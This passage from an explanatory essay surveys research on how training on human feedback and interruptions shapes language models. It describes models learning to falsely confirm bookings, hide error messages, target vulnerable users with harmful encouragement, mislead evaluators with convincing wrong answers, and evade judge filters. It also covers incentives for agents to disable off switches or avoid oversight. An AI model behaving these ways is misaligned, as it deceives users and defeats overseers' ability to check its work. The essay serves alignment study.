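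*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other kinds of learning. It distinguishes two ways in which an agent can avoid interference. The agent can steer towards situations with less oversight, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can choose actions that don't trigger the overseer's rules. Methods that maximise the total reward they observe create an incentive for both. Q-learning creates neither incentive, and one version of Sarsa creates an incentive to steer towards less oversight. However, an agent that ignores interference also fails to learn that it should avoid damaging itself.

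The methods used to train language models most closely resemble those that maximise total reward. Policy gradient training makes whole responses more or less probable according to the reward they received, so an interruption that lowers the reward affects how those probabilities change. Orseau and Armstrong doubted that methods of this type could easily be made safely interruptible.

A deeper difficulty in using their result here is that they assume the developer has already written a correct reward, so interruptions add nothing and the agent can safely ignore them. A developer who learns from rejections has no such reward. If a programmer stops an agent that is about to delete the wrong files, the stop may be the only sign in the data that deleting them was wrong, and an agent that ignored it would learn nothing from the incident.

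### The off-switch game

The theory of the off switch offers another approach, in which the agent treats a stop as information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. If the plan is worth U to the person, the results are:

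| Robot's choice | Person allows the plan | Person switches the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce the plan and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 10 and a 30% chance that it is −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the person knows U and stops only bad plans, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person prevents the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

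The advantage shrinks if the robot is confident and the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the plan is worth 10, and the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.7 on average and waiting about 8.9, so the robot does better to bypass the person. That can even be the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

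A penalty for being stopped gives the robot a reason to avoid every stop, even one that would prevent harm to the person it is supposed to help. In the first example, waiting is worth 7 without a penalty. If the robot loses 25 points each time it is stopped, waiting is worth 7 − 0.3 × 25 = −0.5, and acting without permission becomes the better choice.

Unlike the robot in this game, a language model trained on rejections gets its reward from what people did, and nothing in the usual training makes it treat that reward as uncertain evidence of what they want. The game is more useful as a test of a proposed reward, because the developer can calculate whether asking for permission still earns a higher expected reward than acting without it when each stop lowers the reward.

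### Robots that learn from interventions

The penalty works well in some settings. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots with a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervened and 0 for every other step. They reasoned that people can often see a mistake without being able to show the best way to avoid it. A safety driver who brakes just before a collision has identified a problem, but a car that copied the driver would only learn to brake hard at the last moment. A car trained to avoid the intervention would learn to stay out of that situation.

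In a simulated walking task, RLIF scored 103, where 100 is good performance, although the expert supervising it scored about 20. A method that imitated the expert's corrections scored 12. On real robots, with a person intervening, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success in six rounds of practice, or about 20 minutes. It reached 95% success at unfolding a cloth.

The results depend heavily on when people intervene. In the walking task, the expert intervened when a separate measure of quality rated its own action clearly better than the robot's. With the same weak expert but interventions at random moments, RLIF scored 19. For a language model, complaints about justified refusals would be worse than random ones, because they consistently penalize correct behavior.

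These robots also had no good way to avoid intervention except by doing the task. They couldn't hide the peg from the person or word a report to make a failure sound like success. A robot could in principle avoid the penalty by doing nothing, but the simulated expert would intervene whenever moving was clearly better. A coding agent has many more ways to avoid intervention, and the person supervising it often sees only a summary of its work.

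The evidence from Composer and from length limits shows that discarding failures can create a loophole in language-model training. The argument that penalties teach models to avoid human oversight rests more on theory and on simpler agents. Neither the theory of interruption nor the robot experiments involved a language model. Langlois and Everitt cite one experiment in which a simpler agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

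### Judging the work instead of the stop

Instead of discarding or penalising interrupted work, a developer can have someone review what the agent did before the interruption and decide whether it contained a fault. Work that was good until the user changed plans keeps its reward, and a dangerous command gets a penalty because it was dangerous. The developer has to apply the same standard to uninterrupted work so that the interruption itself doesn't affect the reward.

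Reviewing a random sample of the accepted work can be enough. In the database example, suppose a reviewer checks a random share q of the accepted work and always recognises a buried command, which changes its reward from +1 to −1. The average reward for burying the command is then 1 − 2q. Careful work gets 0.4, so it has the higher average reward once q exceeds 30%. A larger penalty reduces the number of reviews needed. At −5, the average reward for burying the command is 1 − 6q, and reviewing just over 10% is enough.

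A reviewer who recognises the command only half the time would have to check twice as much. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell which work the reviewer will check and can't write the script so that the reviewer misses the command too.

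## Manipulating and deceiving the people who give feedback

Suppose the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds through a payment tool, and the tool returns an error. If the chatbot reports the error, the customer will probably click thumbs-down. It could instead write "Your refund has been issued", which the customer can't check for several days. It could add that banks often hold refunds for weeks, so that the customer later blames the bank. Or it could talk the customer into keeping the shoes. These last three replies may each get a thumbs-up, though none of them fixes the payment.

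Feedback gaming means getting good feedback by influencing or misleading the person who gives it. A reward based on someone's judgement depends on what that person sees, believes and wants, as well as on the quality of the work. Changing what the person sees, believes or wants can raise the reward as much as doing better work. The model doesn't need to plan any deception, because if it occasionally writes a misleading reply by chance and users approve, training makes such replies more probable. When a model avoids risky work, the user knows that the work isn't done, but a user who believes a false confirmation that it was done has no reason to complain.

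### An error that the rater can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. They assume that the rater reads a record of the work, forms a belief about the events behind it, and tends to prefer the record that suggests the better outcome. Write G(s) for the true value of a sequence of events s, and o for the record that the rater sees. The reward model then learns

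G_obs(s) = Σ B(s' | o) × G(s'), summed over all possible sequences s'

where B(s' | o) is the probability that the rater gives to s' after reading o. Training on this reward favours work that looks good to the rater.

In their main example, an agent installs software and can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A failure with a hidden error is worth −4, because the user has to find the fault without an error message. When the log is empty, the rater assigns probability h to the agent having hidden an error and 1 − h to it never having tried.

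| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 4 | 4 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3 | 5 − 2h |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −4h |

Hiding errors looks best whenever h is below 50%. A rater who puts h at 20% gives it a value of 4.6, although its true value is 3. If the penalty for a hidden failure were 10 points instead of 4, an h of 20% would be enough to remove the incentive to hide errors.

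Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the agent's work more than they would under the best policy, which makes the agent look better. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, a rater who distrusts short logs may teach the agent to print long ones, even though nobody wants to read them.

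They prove that these faults are unavoidable under certain conditions. If each sequence of events always produces the same record, and training finds a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The result also covers DPO. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who doesn't know how the agent behaves. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average. Real users know far less, though they would learn to distrust an empty log after a few bad surprises.

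A developer could try to correct for the rater's beliefs during training. In four small simulated cases, this approach found the best policy three times, once by luck, while ordinary training never found it. But a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback may not reveal how much the user minds the suppression. The developer would also have to know what each rater believes. Showing the rater the error is simpler where possible.

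### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on user feedback produces manipulation and deception. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their test situations. The model talked to simulated users, and a language model predicted how satisfied each user would be. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as good and the worst-rated as bad, then trained the model on them with KTO, which doesn't need paired examples. They repeated this with the updated model until the reward stopped rising.

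| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the desire, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if it hadn't tried to book |
| Action advice | A user is unsure about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and push the user towards it |
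| Political questions | The wording of a question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the method reinforces only what the model writes, and the starting model rarely wrote anything harmful. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, suggest that the cause was how the training data was selected. Each round drew 160 conversations but trained on only the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated, so one unusual reply could enter the training data if its user liked it.

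The booking result is the closest to Lang's example. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned an error and good feedback when it falsely confirmed the booking. Users who received a false confirmation would have found out at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training, so the effect isn't limited to Llama. The action-advice setting is less convincing because a simulated user who took the harmful action enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

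They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case, and almost never reconsidered it. Training had not included any written reasoning, so rewarding the replies was enough to change how the model reasoned. A developer who reads such reasoning for signs of bad intentions might find only apparent concern for the user.

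### Two users in a hundred

Few people seeking therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of therapy talk in which most simulated users preferred sound advice. The model saw a short background description of each user, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise the others appropriately. It also learned this when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

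A simple calculation shows why a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while everyone else gives the opposite ratings.

| Policy | Average rating when 2% are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 1.00 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.04, which a developer could easily overlook. But in a conversation with a vulnerable user, encouragement scores 2 points higher than sound advice, as large a difference as in any other conversation. The model can learn from that difference if it can tell vulnerable users from others. Manual checks can miss the problem too, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

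Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Williams and colleagues ran two public sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on the trained models. Scores often didn't change even when every user in training had been vulnerable. With 2% vulnerable users, the differences from the original model disappeared. These tests use general prompts, which lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, although nobody planted this one.

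They recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of prompts used in training and developing tests specifically for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes such tests on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The tests measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. They address the problem much more directly than a toxicity score does, but a model that manipulates only users with a certain profile could still pass if the participants don't fit that profile.

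### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data to every round of training. The data came from two public datasets in which people had compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The models' harmful behaviour in therapy talk barely decreased, but their scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy worked. A likely reason is that the safety data resembled the tests more than the conversations with vulnerable users, so the model could learn to behave safely on the tests without changing how it treated those users.

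The second remedy was a filter. GPT-4o-mini judged each conversation before it entered the training data, in one of four ways:

- It decided whether the model's behaviour was harmful, and the researchers dropped the conversation if it was.
- It made the same decision with the help of a written set of principles.
- It scored the harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped any conversation that scored above 2.
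- It used the first prompt, but the researchers kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do.

The filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If the user drops the idea, the failed tool call never comes up. The question also sounds considerate, so a judge has little reason to object to it, whereas a false confirmation is plainly wrong.

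The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the judge had passed. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge often failed to detect the harm.

Unlike the user or a judge who reads only the conversation, a developer can see the tool's error in the product's log. An automatic check could penalise any reply that fails to report a failed booking. This would catch both the lie and the question about the weather, since neither mentions the failure. Developers have no such record for checking advice about drugs or a marriage.

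### Follow-up experiments and simulated users

The original experiments used models from 2024. Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated vulnerable users than other users, then ranked the models by this gap and by size.

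| Setting | Rank correlation between model size and the gap in harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were therefore safer in therapy talk, where they found ways to please vulnerable users without encouraging harm, but more dangerous in the other settings. Further experiments traced this reversal to features such as whether the prompt gave the model the role of a therapist and whether the model had to infer a user's vulnerability from their writing style, which larger models can probably do better.

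Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, but sycophancy scores did in the action-advice setting. There, models that scored as less sycophantic before training showed a smaller gap (a correlation of −0.87). A sycophancy test may help a developer choose a starting model, although such tests missed much of the harm after training in the earlier study.

Eshuijs and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several of the model's responses to the same prompt. A model trained this way can learn a harmful reply only if it already writes such replies fairly often, so its original safety training offers some protection. They found that this protection disappears when the training responses come from another source, which is a reason for caution about training on logs from another model or a much older version.

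Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found that dishonesty learned from user feedback can spread beyond the training conversations. They simulated 20,000 conversations with a mix of benign and biased users and trained the assistant on the resulting feedback. A 10% share of biased users was enough to make the assistant less honest on separate tests of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

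All of these studies used relatively small open models, and those in the 2026 study were no newer than the original Llama 3. The results confirm that the effect doesn't depend on one model or training method, but a leading model from 2026 might be harder to corrupt.

The most important objection is that all the users were simulated. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) cites several studies in which language models playing people differed systematically from real people in their behavior. For the therapy conversations, the researchers also instructed the simulator to reward harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore assumes that some users give such feedback and tests what happens when a model is trained on it.

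Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users behave this way. Testing it on real people would be costly and hard to justify ethically, since the trained model might encourage drug use. They also argue that user feedback should be easier to game than paid annotation, because a model usually has no information about the annotator but can get a lot about the user from the conversation.

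Their reply is strongest for booking assistance, where the tool error is hidden and a false confirmation can deceive ordinary users. It is less certain that a model would learn to target vulnerable users, because real feedback is sparse. If 2% of users are vulnerable and 1–3% of users rate their conversations, 100,000 conversations yield only 20 to 60 ratings from vulnerable users. A small company might never collect enough for its model to learn the pattern. A service with ten million conversations would collect 2,000 to 6,000.

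### Human evaluators approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then hired people to judge whether the outputs were correct, without telling them which came from a model before RLHF and which from one after it.

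Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and its supporting argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could write and run their own tests. Correct judgements earned higher pay. Question answering used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

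| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. A developer relying on their approval would have concluded that training had worked.

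After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

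Carelessness doesn't explain the results, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

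The programming result is limited as evidence about human feedback because the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, since evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. This reward matched human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other, but using it meant training directly on a shortcut that evaluators were known to take. The general reward for question answering is better evidence, because it came from ordinary preferences and training with it still made wrong answers more persuasive.

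In earlier work, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than chance at detecting the misleading programs, so a detector that finds planted deception may miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

The evaluators judged answers to other people's questions under time pressure. An actual user may have more time and a greater stake in the answer, but may also want to believe it.

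### How users rated harmful conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users of Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone, which they define as leading the person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so researchers didn't have to read them.

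Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, often because Claude emphatically confirmed a theory about persecution or a special spiritual identity. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All three kinds of potentially disempowering conversation had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some transcripts also contained signs of actual harm. Where users seemed to have acted or made a judgement against their own values, the share of thumbs-up was far below average, and the users often expressed regret. Where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share was still above average, presumably because they didn't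 know the belief was false.

These are correlations. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for reassurance may simply rate generously. In most of the conversations about false beliefs, the user sought confirmation, so the study doesn't show that training on thumbs ratings taught Claude to give it, though it does suggest that such training would reward Claude for doing so.

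Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best of increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the samples grew. The reward model neither discouraged such replies nor favoured them, as users' ratings might have suggested it would. The prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

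### Ratings given too early

The users who regretted sending a message could say so only after seeing its effects, but most feedback comes earlier. A customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is rating the outcome they expect, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives the model an incentive to make people too optimistic. Even a careful and honest rater can't avoid the problem by reading the reply more closely, because they haven't seen the outcome yet.

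Their remedy is to collect the judgement after the outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones raises ethical problems, so reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) uses simulated outcomes:

1. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, for example whether the television has the feature the user needed.
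3. The rater sees this outcome and then compares the conversation with another one.
4. The developer trains on the comparisons with PPO or DPO as usual.

The simulation must not rely on the chatbot's claims. If it did, a chatbot that called every television excellent would also improve the simulated outcomes. An independent simulator can still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't raise its reward by causing them.

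Liang and colleagues tested the method in online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, mostly with simulated users. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision as follows:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

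Training a Llama 2 model on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered the average score below zero. In one case, the model falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the score, and in the same example the model correctly said that no television on offer had 8K.

They then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama 3, one trained on each kind of rating.

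| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The ratings at the end of the conversation were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would have missed the difference.

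The study's design favoured the method in some ways. Participants chose from a few set questions and read prepared answers, and the researchers told them which requirement the product had to meet. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to look up, but there is no comparable list of facts for predicting how a quarrel will end. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

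Hindsight can also leave some manipulation unpunished. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that a suitable product had been available. A chatbot that talked them out of buying would have escaped blame, much like the booking assistant that asked about the weather. To prevent this, the developer would have to show people what they missed. Hindsight also doesn't help when events never correct a false belief, as with the users who kept the false beliefs Claude had confirmed.

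Where outcomes arrive within weeks, a developer can ask real users again. Suppose customers give a false promise of a refund in 14 days 4.5 out of 5 at first and 1 out of 5 three weeks later, while an honest answer of 30 days gets 3 and then 3.5. If a share s of the ratings comes late, the averages are

false promise: 4.5 − 3.5s

honest answer: 3 + 0.5s

The honest answer wins only when s is above 37.5%. Few people answer a survey weeks after a conversation, so late ratings might make up only 10% of the total. Each would then have to count more than 5.4 times as much as an early one for the honest answer to win. The shop could also train on the late ratings alone, but it would have fewer ratings and would have to wait weeks before each update.
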